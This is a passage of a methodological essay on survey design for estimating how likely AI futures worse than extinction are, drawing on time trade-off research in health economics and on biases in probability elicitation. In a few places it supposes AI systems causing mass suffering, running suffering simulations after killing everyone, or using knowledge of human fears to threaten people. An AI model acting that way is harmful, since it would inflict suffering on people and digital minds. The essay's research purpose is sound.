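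A low probability can also matter a great deal if the outcome is bad enough. When *k* is 100, a 0.1 percent chance of the worse outcome lowers the expected value of the future about as much as a 10 percent chance of extinction. The objection is stronger for very small probabilities. In one rough calculation, Tomasik assumes that the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering could then do more harm than good even if the chance of a sign error were only slightly above one in a million. Hardly anyone could say whether they think the chance is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand, so a survey would be of little use here.

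Separate figures would matter less if the same measures reduced both risks. Ajantaival's *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (2025) lists several risk factors that the two share, including fanaticism, escalating conflicts and vengeful leaders. He compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery that has some terrible outcomes, and reducing s-risks to improving the tickets we already have. People who disagree about how many tickets to buy can still agree that better tickets are worth having. He also acknowledges trade-offs.

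Even without any trade-off, suppose a government's limited budget covers only one of two programmes. One cuts the probability of extinction by 1 percentage point, the other cuts the probability of the worse outcome by 0.5 points, and in both cases the probability moves to a good future. The first programme gains 1 hundredth and the second gains 0.5(1 + *k*) hundredths, so the second is better whenever *k* is above 1. But the first always looks twice as good on the combined figure, which it cuts by 1 point rather than 0.5.

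People also disagree about which futures are worse than extinction. They would disagree, for example, about Daniel's universe that is one quarter suffering. Gloor gives the example of a "flawed paradise", in which only 1 percent of lives are constantly miserable. On some views this future is close to the best possible one, but on strongly suffering-focused views it is much closer to the worst. A survey's probability for "worse than extinction" therefore cannot mean the same thing to people who hold these different views.

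When a survey uses a combined category, respondents must judge for themselves which futures are bad enough to count, so the combined figure hides their disagreement without resolving it. If a survey instead described a flawed paradise and asked how likely it was, people who disagree about how bad that future would be could all use the answer and apply their own values to it.

Respondents asked separately about lasting misery would probably be guessing, but anyone who includes it in a combined answer is already guessing how likely it is. When MichaelStJules raised a similar doubt about AI safety research, steve2152 imagined two teams about to play an unfamiliar board game. The team that spends an hour studying the rules will probably beat the one that watches television. The comparison is less reassuring for surveys, because a respondent who has never thought about lasting misery is more like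 the team that watched television. A "don't know" from that person would be more useful than an answer of 5 percent, which would hide the fact that they don't know.

Publicity about such outcomes might also do harm. Yudkowsky worries that an AI with a detailed picture of what people fear most could be closer to bringing it about, or could tell someone else what to threaten. He suggests that people who label examples for an AI could use the same label for death and for fates worse than death. That is a reason to combine the categories in training data, but researchers can ask people how likely they think a permanent tyranny is without describing torture in detail or making the answers part of an AI system's goals.

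One danger is that a reader who sees a high probability of outcomes worse than extinction will conclude that extinction would be preferable. Gloor argues that even people who care mainly about preventing suffering should not try to make extinction more likely. He recommends that they work with the many people who care deeply about human survival to make the future less miserable.

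## How health researchers measure states worse than death

Whether the first policy in the last section did more good than harm depended on *k*, which measures how bad the worse outcome is compared with how good a good future is. Health economists have estimated similar numbers for illnesses for decades. They compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that make it more bearable, so they need one scale for both. On this scale, full health has a value of 1 and being dead has a value of 0. Multiplying the value of a person's health by the number of years they spend in it gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Some states have values below 0 because people say they would rather be dead than in them.

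Most researchers have not measured states worse than death. Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead*, reviewed 369 studies that used the method described below. In 333 of them, or 90 percent, the researchers assumed that every state was better than death. Most writers of AI surveys similarly list extinction as the worst outcome.

Researchers who work on the EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire, had to address the problem because health services need a value for every state the questionnaire describes, including the worst. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels of severity for each, which makes 243 states, and a newer version has five, which makes 3,125.

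### Ten years ill or fewer years well

The method is called the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living for ten years in a poor state of health and then dying. The alternative is to live for only *x* years, but in full health. The interviewer changes *x* until the person finds the two lives equally good. If *v* is the value of a year in the poor state, then

10*v* = *x*, so *v* = *x*/10.

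Someone who is indifferent between ten years with chronic back pain and six healthy years values life with that pain at 0.6. The worse the state, the more years people will give up to avoid it. Someone who would give up all ten years values the state at 0 or below, but the question can't measure how far below because they have no more years to give up.

### The British procedure below zero

In 1993, researchers at the University of York interviewed 3,395 people to find values for the three-level EQ-5D. They used a different task for states worse than death. The interviewer first offered a choice between ten years in the state and immediate death. If the respondent chose death, the next choice was between dying at once and living for 10 − *x* years in the state followed by *x* years in full health. The interviewer again varied *x* until the two options seemed equally good. Death counts 0,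 so at that point

(10 − *x*)*v* + *x* = 0, and therefore *v* = −*x*/(10 − *x*).

The healthy years come last because, when an earlier version of the task put them first, a respondent could have planned to enjoy them and then commit suicide before the bad years began. Researchers would have learned nothing about the bad state from that person's answer. A weakness of the new order is that some people may not believe anyone could recover fully from such a terrible condition.

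Above zero, the formula always divides by ten, so the value can't exceed 1. Below zero, each extra healthy year also takes a year away from the bad state, so the top of the fraction grows while the bottom shrinks. The table shows some possible answers and two ways researchers later rescaled them.

| Years in the state | Healthy years needed to make up for them | Raw value | Rescaled in Britain | Rescaled in the United States |
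|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 9 | −9 | −0.90 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 |

The lowest value was −39 only because the York team let people trade time in steps of three months. Tilling and colleagues point out that steps of one year would have made it −9, and steps of one month −119. A respondent who would not accept any time in the state gives it a value of minus infinity. People who believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would value torture this way. A single such answer would make the average minus infinity too, so researchers have to set a lower limit on the scale.

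Even a single value of −39 can greatly lower an average. If 39 people value a state at 1 and one person values it at −39, the mean is 0, the value assigned to being dead.

### From −39 to −1

Dolan, who derived the British values in *Modelling valuations for health states* (1997), replaced the raw negative values with −*x*/10. This is the same as replacing each raw value *v* with *v*/(1 − *v*), the form used in *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, and it turns −39 into −0.975. Researchers in the United States divided the negative values by 39 instead. Both methods keep the answers in order and stop them from going below −1, but a raw answer of −1 becomes −0.50 with the British method and −0.03 with the US method.

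Rescaling can also change whether the mean rates a state as better or worse than death. Suppose three people value a state at 0.5 and a fourth gives it a raw value of −3. The mean is −0.38, which is worse than death. Dolan's method changes the fourth answer to −0.75, which raises the mean to 0.19. Without any change in individual preferences, the group now seems to prefer the state to death.

This happened to many of the British results. In *The episodic random utility model unifies time trade-off and discrete choice approaches*, Craig and Busschbach (2009) reanalysed the answers for 42 states and proposed their own estimate, which gives less weight to answers that involve only a short time in the bad state.

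| Treatment of the same answers | Mean value of the worst state | States below zero, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | −8.88 | 31 |
| Dolan's rescaling | −0.54 | 16 |
| Craig and Busschbach's estimate | −0.30 | 3 |

Extreme anxiety or depression with no other health problem had a raw mean of −0.32 and a rescaled mean of 0.39. Which is closer to the truth depends on how much weight a minority with very strong feelings should get, which researchers cannot determine from the interviews.

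There is also no theoretical reason to stop at −1. In *A uniform Time Trade Off method for states better and worse than dead*, Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2009) mention people who have been tortured, of whom one might truly say that it would have been better if they had never been born. It is coherent to say, as the QALY scale implies, that a person who dies at 50 after a healthy life does as well as one who is healthy until 53 and then spends a year at −3. Other researchers have argued for a much higher floor of −0.25, because they doubt that anyone can experience a state as bad as −1.

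A floor on the scale can determine whether a policy looks beneficial. The first policy in the last section helped only if *k* was below 3. If a survey had recorded people's values on a scale that stopped at −1, *k* could not have been more than 1, so the policy would have looked beneficial whatever respondents believed.

### Healthy years first

Devlin and colleagues tested a way to use one task on both sides of zero, building on an idea from two other health economists. They put a "lead time" of healthy years in front of the bad state. A respondent compares 15 healthy years followed by ten years in the state with *x* years in full health. When the two lives seem equally good,

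15 + 10*v* = *x*, so *v* = (*x* − 15)/10.

An answer of 20 years gives 0.5, an answer of 15 gives 0, and an answer of 9 gives −0.6. The denominator stays the same, so values no longer fall towards −39. Respondents can also move between positive and negative values without being asked whether the state is worse than death.

The team interviewed 109 members of the public in South Yorkshire, mostly about severe states. The new method removed the peak of answers at exactly 0 that the British study had found. But 16 people, or 15 percent, used up the whole lead time on the worst state, meaning they would rather die at once than live 15 healthy years followed by ten years in that state. The task could not record values below −1.5, so theirs may have been lower. Devlin and colleagues also suspected that some of these people simply wanted to say that the state was dreadful, and that their answers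 did not measure how bad they thought it was.

Before the trade-offs, the same respondents had ranked cards showing the health states, including one for "dead". Almost everyone put "dead" last, yet many of them then gave up healthy years in a way that implied some states were worse. Devlin and colleagues suggest that ranking death last is a gut reaction, or that people read the list as a sequence of worsening health that ends in death. An earlier study had found the same pattern even when the trade-offs came first. Ranking death last is therefore poor evidence that people consider nothing worse.

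### The composite method

Larger tests of lead time went less well. Respondents gave up more years when the researchers offered them a longer lead time, so the design influenced the values. Many people who answered online or in groups also rushed through the task.

Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, therefore combined the two methods. Every respondent starts with the ordinary choice between ten years in the state and up to ten healthy years. Only those who give up all ten healthy years go on to a second task, which adds ten healthy years before the ten in the bad state. If a respondent finds *x* healthy years as good as that twenty-year life, the state's value is (*x* − 10)/10. Someone who answers five years gives the state −0.5, and someone who would rather die now gives it −1.

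The team tried this in face-to-face interviews with 121 people in Rotterdam, each of whom valued ten states. The mean value was 0.946 for slight trouble with walking and −0.104 for a state with extreme problems in four areas and moderate problems in the fifth. Of the participants, 98 percent found the instructions clear, but 60 percent found it difficult to decide exactly where the two lives were equal.

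The design again sets the floor, which is minus the number of lead years divided by the number of years in the state, so ten years of each give −1. Devlin and colleagues had suggested five healthy years followed by one bad year, which would allow values down to −5. The composite method has since become the standard for the five-level EQ-5D.

### Bunching at 0 and −1

Answers for severe states in the Rotterdam study bunched at 0 and −1. People who answered 0 may have judged the state exactly as bad as death, or may have found 0 a convenient place to stop. An answer of −1 is harder to use because the interviewer asks nothing further, so it means "−1 or lower". In *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong*, which covers a version of the questionnaire for young people, 16.5 percent of the answers from 203 participants were negative, and about a quarter of those were exactly −1. A statistical model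 that allows for the cut-off lowered the mean for the worst state from −0.232 to −0.258. That correction is an inference from the other answers.

People also differ greatly in how many health states they consider worse than death. *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation* (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2022) used answers from 983 people in the Netherlands who had each valued ten states. Of these people, 382 (39 percent) rated no state worse than death, 150 rated one state worse, and two rated all ten worse. Overall, about 21 percent of the answers were negative, meaning that they rated a state worse than death.

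Earlier researchers noticed that the average negative value hardly changed as states got more severe, and concluded that answers below zero were mostly noise. Roudijk and colleagues found a better explanation. Suppose one person values a severe state at −0.4 and a worse state at −0.7, while another values the first at 0.2 and the second at −0.1. Both people think the second state is worse, but the average of the negative answers is −0.4 for both states, because the second person's answer is negative only for the worse one. When the team analysed each respondent separately, values fell with severity, and they fell faster below zero than above it. Averaging only the negative answers can therefore hide differences in severity that the question was meant to measure.

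Results for a whole country can also change. The worst state had a value of −0.594 in the British set from the 1990s. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, interviewed 996 people in England using the composite method and the five-level questionnaire, and valued the worst state at −0.285. They put 5.1 percent of states below zero, compared with more than a third in the old set. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are good value for the health service, did not accept the new values, and its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) cites concerns about the data and the modelling.

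*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) then used the composite method again, with 1,200 adults from across the United Kingdom and stricter quality checks. It put the worst state at −0.567, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. NICE has required the new values since 27 August 2026. It is somewhat reassuring that the value is back near the old figure, but this may be partly a coincidence, because the questionnaire, the task and the statistical model had all changed since the 1990s.

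### What carries over to questions about the future

The most useful idea for surveys about AI is to ask first whether an outcome is better or worse than the zero point, and then by how much. The first answer is informative even if the second is little more than a guess. It also doesn't depend on a floor, as long as researchers report how many people gave each answer instead of relying on the mean.

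The first step still needs careful wording. In the old British data, the gap in value between neighbouring states was at least twice as large around zero as elsewhere. Tilling and colleagues think the stark choice between a bad state and immediate death may have led people to exaggerate how much they disliked the state. Asking people directly whether a future is worse than extinction could have a similar effect.

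Whoever designs the second step must choose and defend a lower limit. A scale from −1 to 1 rules out the view that the worst futures are many times as bad as the best ones are good, so it isn't neutral even though it is symmetrical. Researchers can at least report how many answers are at the limit and show whether their conclusions would change if it were lower.

Other parts of the method fit the future of humanity badly. The Rotterdam interviewers asked people to imagine the choice for "someone like you", so respondents weighed their own pain against their own healthy years. In a whole world, some people may flourish while others are in agony, so a respondent must decide whether one person's happiness can make up for another's misery. Zero would also stand for extinction instead of one patient's death. A patient who dies has already had a life, and other people live on, whereas extinction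 ends every life and prevents all later ones.

Experience also affects how people value health states. In the South Yorkshire study, people who had been seriously ill gave higher time trade-off values, perhaps because they knew how well people can adapt. AI risk surveys can't make a similar comparison, because nobody has lived under a permanent AI tyranny.

A time trade-off measures how bad people think a state would be, not how likely they think it is, because the interviewer tells them to suppose that they will be in it. Two people could both value permanent misery at −39 even if one thinks it has a 3 percent chance of happening and the other thinks the chance is one in a million.

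## How separate questions could be written and tested

Measuring how likely people think the worst AI futures are takes new questions, and their wording has to settle several things that ESPAI's "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" leaves to each respondent. A definition at the start could settle most of them:

> An outcome worse than extinction is a future that you judge, by your own values, to be worse overall than one in which nothing can feel pleasure or pain. Your judgement should take into account the welfare of every being that can feel, including humans, animals and digital minds. It should cover the whole future from the arrival of HLMI onwards, so a terrible period does not qualify if enough good follows it.

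This definition can cover a world where humans flourish while billions of digital minds suffer, or one where a small, miserable population dies out after 300 years.

Because the comparison is with an empty future, respondents would also count a future in which an AI system kills everyone and then runs simulations full of suffering, even though it begins with extinction.

If respondents judge which futures are worse than extinction, people with different values may disagree about whether the same future qualifies. A survey could instead count a future as worse than extinction if most of its inhabitants would rather never have existed, so that every respondent applies the same test. But developers might train digital minds to be content with anything, and a minority could be in agony without the future qualifying.

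### Three ways to ask

The simplest change to ESPAI is a sixth option:

> Assume that HLMI will exist at some point. How good or bad do you expect the long-run future to be after that? Please divide 100 percent among these six possibilities.

The first four possibilities would be the same as ESPAI's, from "extremely good" down to "on balance bad". The last two would be:

> - Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction), but not worse than extinction
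> - Worse than extinction, as defined above

AI Impacts could add the last two answers together and compare the total, at least roughly, with its earlier results. However, someone with a strongly suffering-focused view may think a future that is only "on balance bad" is worse than an empty one, and would have to choose between two options on the list that both fit.

A two-stage question keeps five options, but changes the lowest one to "human extinction, or an outcome worse than extinction". Anyone who gives it more than 0 percent then sees a follow-up:

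> Suppose that the last possibility comes true. What is the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that the outcome is worse than extinction?

Multiplying the two answers gives the probability of the worse outcome. Anna, who fears only extinction, would answer 5 percent and then 0 percent. Ben, who puts extinction at 2 percent and lasting mass suffering at 3 percent, would answer 5 percent and then 60 percent. But Ben might misread the follow-up and answer 3 percent, his overall probability of mass suffering. The researchers would then calculate 5 percent of 3 percent, or 0.15 percent, a twentieth of his actual estimate.

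The remaining format describes conditions and leaves the value judgment to a separate item:

> (a) Consider humans and any digital minds that can suffer at least as much as a human. What is the probability that, at some time after HLMI first exists, at least a quarter of them will be in severe pain or distress on most days, with no way to escape, and that this situation will last for at least 1,000 years?
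>
> (b) Suppose this happens to exactly a quarter of them, the rest live good lives, and nothing better or worse follows. Would that future be better than, about as good as, or worse than an empty one?

Answers to (a) don't depend on respondents' values. Different people could answer (b), since AI researchers have no special authority on whether happiness makes up for misery. The description leaves out animals because some respondents would say that farm animals already fit it.

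But (a) covers only the conditions it describes. It excludes a future in which a fifth of all minds suffer forever, which many people would consider worse than an empty one. It also includes a future in which a terrible thousand years are followed by a million good ones. Asking about several durations and several shares of minds suffering would help, but would make the survey longer.

### What happens when a question names an outcome

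Any of these formats draws attention to an outcome that respondents might not otherwise have considered, which can change their answers. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. In their theory, a person weighs the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis against the evidence for its alternative. If *s*(*H*) is the support for the hypothesis and *s*(*A*) the support for the alternative, the judged probability is

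*s*(*H*) / (*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*)).

Breaking a hypothesis into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, can remind people of cases they had overlooked or make familiar cases more vivid. In one experiment, people estimated that 58 percent of deaths in the United States have natural causes. Others separately estimated 18 percent for cancer, 22 percent for heart attacks and 33 percent for other natural causes, a total of 73 percent.

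Suppose a researcher's support for "extremely bad" is 1 and their combined support for all other futures is 19. The researcher answers 1/20, or 5 percent. If the question also mentions lasting misery, and this adds 0.5 to the support for "extremely bad", the answer rises to 1.5/20.5, or about 7 percent, even though the researcher has learned nothing new about AI.

Naming an example can also push the answer down. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions and asked them to estimate probabilities. One description was of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated the chance that she hates some types of pets. Others estimated the chance that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of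 pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three versions cover the same possibilities.

Across all the descriptions, the average answer was 56.2 percent with no example and 57.3 percent with a typical one, such as tarantulas. With an untypical example, such as horses, it fell to 44.6 percent. Students who had just memorised a list of words that included the untypical example gave about 55 percent, so having it in mind was not enough to cause the drop.

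Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people judge a category by its typical members, and that mentioning an untypical example makes them also consider a member with little support. They consider whether people average the support for the members instead of adding it. If the researcher above gives lasting misery a support of only 0.2, averaging it with the 1 for extinction gives 0.6, and the answer falls to 0.6/19.6, or about 3 percent.

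Adding "or permanent mass torture" to ESPAI's lowest option could lower the probability respondents give that option, even though the event would be at least as broad as before. A respondent who finds torture far-fetched may think about it instead of extinction. The variety of the examples also affects estimates. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked for the chance that an Italian businessman would travel within a month to one of a list of similar places ("Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city") or a more varied list ("Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki" or some other one). Across many such questions, in four experiments with 1,115 people, varied examples led to higher estimates overall than similar ones.

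Respondents may therefore give a higher number to an option illustrated by a human dictatorship, a cruel AI and suffering simulations than to one illustrated by three kinds of dictatorship. No set of examples is neutral, which is a reason to vary them at random.

### What happens when a question splits an option

Giving outcomes their own lines in a list can also raise the total probability people assign to them. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Experimental Business Research Volume III*, describe an experiment about which business school would top the next *Business Week* ranking. Replacing "a school other than Wharton" with a single option that named Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford "or another school" did not raise its probability, but putting the same schools on separate lines raised their total.

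The probabilities people state depend on how a question divides up the possibilities, which researchers call partition dependence. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) propose that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. With five options, they would start at 20 percent each.

Even rewording a question can change how many possibilities people imagine. When University of Chicago students estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, their median estimate was 30 percent. When others estimated the chance that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, the median was 15 percent. The first wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not, while the second suggests seven, one for each day.

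A simple formula describes the bias. If someone believes an event has probability *b*, and the event takes up *m* of the *n* options, the answer is

(1 − *λ*)*b* + *λ*(*m*/*n*),

where *λ* is the weight on an even split. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) uses a model of this form, which combines the support for an event with a belief that all options are equally likely. Researchers can estimate *λ* by dividing the same range of possibilities in two different ways. Dividing the change in the answer by the change in *m*/*n* gives the weight.

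Fox and colleagues report experiments that allow this calculation. Business students estimated the chance that a stock index would close the year at 4,000 or below. That range was either one of four options or split into three of the four. Members of a society for decision analysts estimated the chance that the society would have more than 1,000 members in five years. That range was either one of five options or split into four of the five.

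| Who and what | Even split | Median answers | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Jakarta stock index | 25% or 75% | 25% or 75% | 100% |
| Students, NASDAQ | 25% or 75% | 25% or 50% | 50% |
| Decision analysts, their society's size | 20% or 80% | 12% or 27% | 25% |

The students knew almost nothing about the Jakarta index, and their median answer was exactly the even split. They rated their knowledge of the NASDAQ at 7 out of 10, and their bias was half as large for that index. The decision analysts' answers still more than doubled, even though they study how to elicit probabilities for a living.

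ESPAI may have the same problem. In 2023, the mean probability was 9 percent for "extremely bad", one of five options, and 16.2 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment, which was a yes-or-no question. If both questions were about the same event, the weight would be 7.2/30, or 24 percent, and the average underlying belief would be about 5.5 percent. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two questions differ in other ways and both medians were 5 percent, although the formula implies that the medians should have differed too.

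Telling respondents to ignore the layout may not help much. In another experiment that Fox and colleagues describe, people divided financial aid among students from different income groups after reading that the groups were arbitrary and that they could give any group 0 or 100 percent. Families with incomes up to $75,000 got 96 percent of the money when five of the six groups covered those incomes, and 48 percent when only one did. Participants were judging fairness rather than probability, but their instructions were as clear as any a survey of AI researchers could give.

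### One belief, several answers

Consider an invented respondent who believes that extinction has a probability of 1.5 percent and an outcome worse than extinction 0.1 percent, and who puts a weight of 20 percent on an even split. That is slightly less than the decision analysts' weight. With five options, extinction and the worse outcome share the lowest one, and the answer is

0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.28 percent.

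With a sixth option, an even split gives each option 16.67 percent. The answers are

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 16.67 = 4.53 percent for extinction, and

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 16.67 = 3.41 percent for the worse outcome.

The two now add up to 7.95 percent, and the figure for the worse outcome is 34 times what the respondent believes.

In the two-stage format, the respondent again gives the lowest of five options 5.28 percent. The worse outcome really makes up 0.1/1.6, or 6.25 percent, of that category. But the follow-up has two possible answers, so the respondent leans towards 50 percent and writes

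0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 50 = 15 percent.

Multiplying 5.28 percent by 15 percent gives about 0.79 percent for the worse outcome, which is still eight times too high.

The descriptive question looks worst. If its description matched the worse outcome exactly, the respondent would be choosing between yes and no, and would answer 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.08 percent. The last column gives the results of the same calculations for someone who thinks the worse outcome is impossible but otherwise has the same beliefs.

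| Format | Believes 0.1% | Believes 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth option | 3.41% | 3.33% |
| Two-stage | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Descriptive, yes or no | 10.08% | 10.00% |

In all three formats, the layout largely determines the answer. A newspaper could report that AI researchers see a 3 percent chance of a future worse than extinction even if all of them considered it impossible.

The two-stage format does best in this example, but it might not in a real survey. With a weight of 50 percent, which business students had for the NASDAQ, a familiar stock index, the two-stage figure would be 3.0 percent and the figure for the sixth option 8.4 percent. Few people have thought as much about lasting misery as those students had about the NASDAQ. On the other hand, plenty of real respondents answer 0, which nobody in the model can do. Some people evidently ignore the even split, and a follow-up that half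 the respondents misread could be less accurate than a clumsy list. To find out which format is more accurate, researchers would have to assign the formats at random and compare the results.

Subtracting one group's average answer from another's would not reliably measure the probability of an outcome worse than extinction when that probability is this small. Suppose one group sees "human extinction or worse" as the lowest of five options, and another sees "human extinction" in its place, with the worse outcome included in "on balance bad". The invented respondent would answer 5.28 percent in the first group and 5.20 percent in the second. Because both lists have five options, the effect of the even split cancels, and the difference of 0.08 percentage points is close to the true 0.1. In practice, though, the respondent would write 5 both times. Even with exact answers, if each group had 1,300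 people and the answers had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points, seven times the difference itself.

Dropping the requirement that answers add up to 100 percent creates a different problem, because the total can then be too high. In the survey of medical diagnoses in *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants judged the probability of each diagnosis on a list that covered all the possibilities. Their answers added up to more than 100 percent, and the total was higher for longer lists.

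### One in how many?

Designers of surveys about very unlikely outcomes also have to choose how respondents state probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on members of the public as part of the XPT. It gave some of them examples of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them state the probability of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who saw the ordinary question (six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5 percent and 1 in 20 million).

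If that experiment is a guide to what AI researchers believe, ESPAI's 5 percent could be almost meaningless. AI Impacts has replied that the effect is "extreme and surprising" and that, as far as Grace knows, researchers have observed it only once. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 percent but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, so rounding does not easily explain the 5. Many respondents also wrote 10 or 50 percent, and they probably did not all have a minuscule number in mind.

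Grace also argues that if people really believed the lower figures, those who had thought more about the subject would have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, but in ESPAI their estimates were no lower. Even if the effect is real, the "1 in X" answers are not necessarily more accurate.

These arguments are good ones about the 5 percent figure but much less reassuring about a question on lasting misery, because Grace concedes that many answers of 0 and 1 percent might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This hardly affects a median of 5 percent or a mean of 16 percent. But if most respondents put lasting misery at 0 or 1 percent, nearly the whole result would depend on what they meant by those two answers.

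The experiment changed both the answer format and the sample odds, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The lightning example may have made people think of very long odds, or the "1 in X" format may have led them to give large round numbers such as a million. A new survey could test these effects separately by randomly assigning people to one of four versions, with percentages or "1 in X", and with or without sample odds. A fifth group could see more ordinary sample odds, such as the 1 in 36 chance of rolling two sixes.

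If the four versions gave answers of 1 percent, 0.1 percent, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, no single figure would be reliable enough to report as the main result. Researchers could still check whether the same people or professions were more worried than others in every version, since that ranking can be meaningful even when the numbers are not.

### Rewards when nobody can check the answer

Better wording won't make people think hard about their answers. Forecasting sites use scores to encourage careful thought, but those scores work poorly for questions about extinction and lasting misery. In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed an alternative called reciprocal scoring. The organisers split forecasters into two groups at random and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast, so they can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in.

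If the penalty is the square of the distance between a person's forecast and the other group's median, the best forecast is whatever the person expects that median to be. Someone who thinks the other group is well informed and trying to find the right answer has good reason to look for it too, because the right answer is the obvious one for strangers to agree on.

On questions about lasting misery, forecasters who are scored on predicting another group's median might converge on a number other than their best estimate. A researcher who has studied the subject and believes the probability is 3 percent may expect the other group, which hasn't studied it, to have a median of 0. The researcher then gets the best score by answering 0. The method works best when forecasters share most of their evidence, and it penalizes forecasters for using knowledge the others lack. It also rewards choosing familiar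 round numbers.

A partial remedy is to have forecasters predict more than the median. They could estimate what share of the other group will put lasting misery at 1 percent or higher. Organisers can check that estimate, and it would still be informative when the median is 0. Forecasters could also record their own belief in a separate answer that doesn't affect their reward. Comparing that belief with their prediction would show who thinks the group is wrong.

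Predictions of what other people will say are easy to misreport, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in November 2025. An early wave of LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the institute's report presented as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

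Readers on a discussion forum pointed out two mistakes. A scenario can be the closest match of three without fully coming true. More seriously, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win.

The two numbers agree only in a special case. If *q* is the probability that progress is rapid, and the panel would choose the rapid scenario with share *a* if it is and share *c* if it isn't, the expected share is

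*qa* + (1 − *q*)*c*.

This equals *q* for every *q* only when *a* is 1 and *c* is 0, that is, when the whole panel always recognises which scenario came true. A forecaster who thinks truly rapid progress is impossible but expects 23 percent of the panel to choose that scenario anyway would also answer 23 percent.

The institute corrected the report, which now gives the result as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. That is harder to put in a headline, but it is what respondents estimated. A question about what share of a future panel will consider the world worse than an empty one would need to be reported with the same care, and would work only if the panel were free to answer.

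Forecasters can also earn rewards for predicting events that happen soon and have some bearing on the distant outcome. One such indicator might be whether, by the end of 2030, any government lets AI systems decide who goes to prison without a human reviewing each case. A forecaster gives the probability of this event and two conditional forecasts for lasting misery, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. With invented answers of 20 percent for the event, and 1 percent and 0.25 percent for misery, the overall probability is

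0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 percent.

In 2031 the organisers can score the 20 percent forecast. They can't score the conditional forecasts, but they can check whether people change their minds as they said they would. If the event happens and the forecaster still says 0.4 percent, either something else has changed or the 1 percent was never a serious estimate. The organisers can also use the two conditional forecasts to judge whether the indicator is worth watching. If it would barely change anyone's estimate, we would learn little from it about misery, however accurately people predict the indicator itself.

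Success with indicators may not settle who is right about the distant future, just as accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions did not.

### Testing the questions

The easiest test is to interview people before running any survey. Using AI Impacts' think-aloud method, interviewers could ask people which category each of these futures belongs in: the comfortable reserve, the regime of torture, an extinction followed by suffering simulations, and Gloor's flawed paradise. For the two-stage format, they could also ask people what they think the second number is a percentage of. People may reasonably disagree about the flawed paradise because they have different values, but if they disagree about whether simulations count at all, the definition needs rewriting.

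The next step is to assign wordings at random. ESPAI has room for this, because it sends most of its questions to between 5 and 50 percent of its respondents. A full test would need six groups:

| Group | Question |
|---|---|
| 1 | ESPAI's current question |
| 2 | Five options with the new introduction and definition, and a lowest option of "extinction or worse" |
| 3 | The same introduction and definition, with "worse than extinction" as a sixth option |
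| 4 | The same as group 2, but with the top option split in two |
| 5 | The two-stage question |
| 6 | The descriptive question and its value item |

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the new wording with no options split. Group 4 measures the effect of a longer list by itself. For the invented respondent, splitting the top option, which has nothing to do with bad futures, would lower the answer for "extinction or worse" from 5.28 to 4.61 percent. If real answers move by a similar amount, researchers can estimate the weight on an even split and allow for it in group 3.

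With as many respondents as in 2023, each group would have about 460 people. If answers for the worse outcome had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 0.7 points. That is small enough to distinguish 3.41 percent from 0.79 percent, but far too large to tell whether the average answer is 0.1 percent or zero.

After giving their numbers, respondents should describe in a sentence or two the future they had in mind for the lowest option. ESPAI already includes some open questions for a random subset of its respondents. The people who sort the descriptions should not know which wording each respondent saw. If half of group 3 describe extinction under "worse than extinction", the figure for that option is unusable, regardless of sample size.

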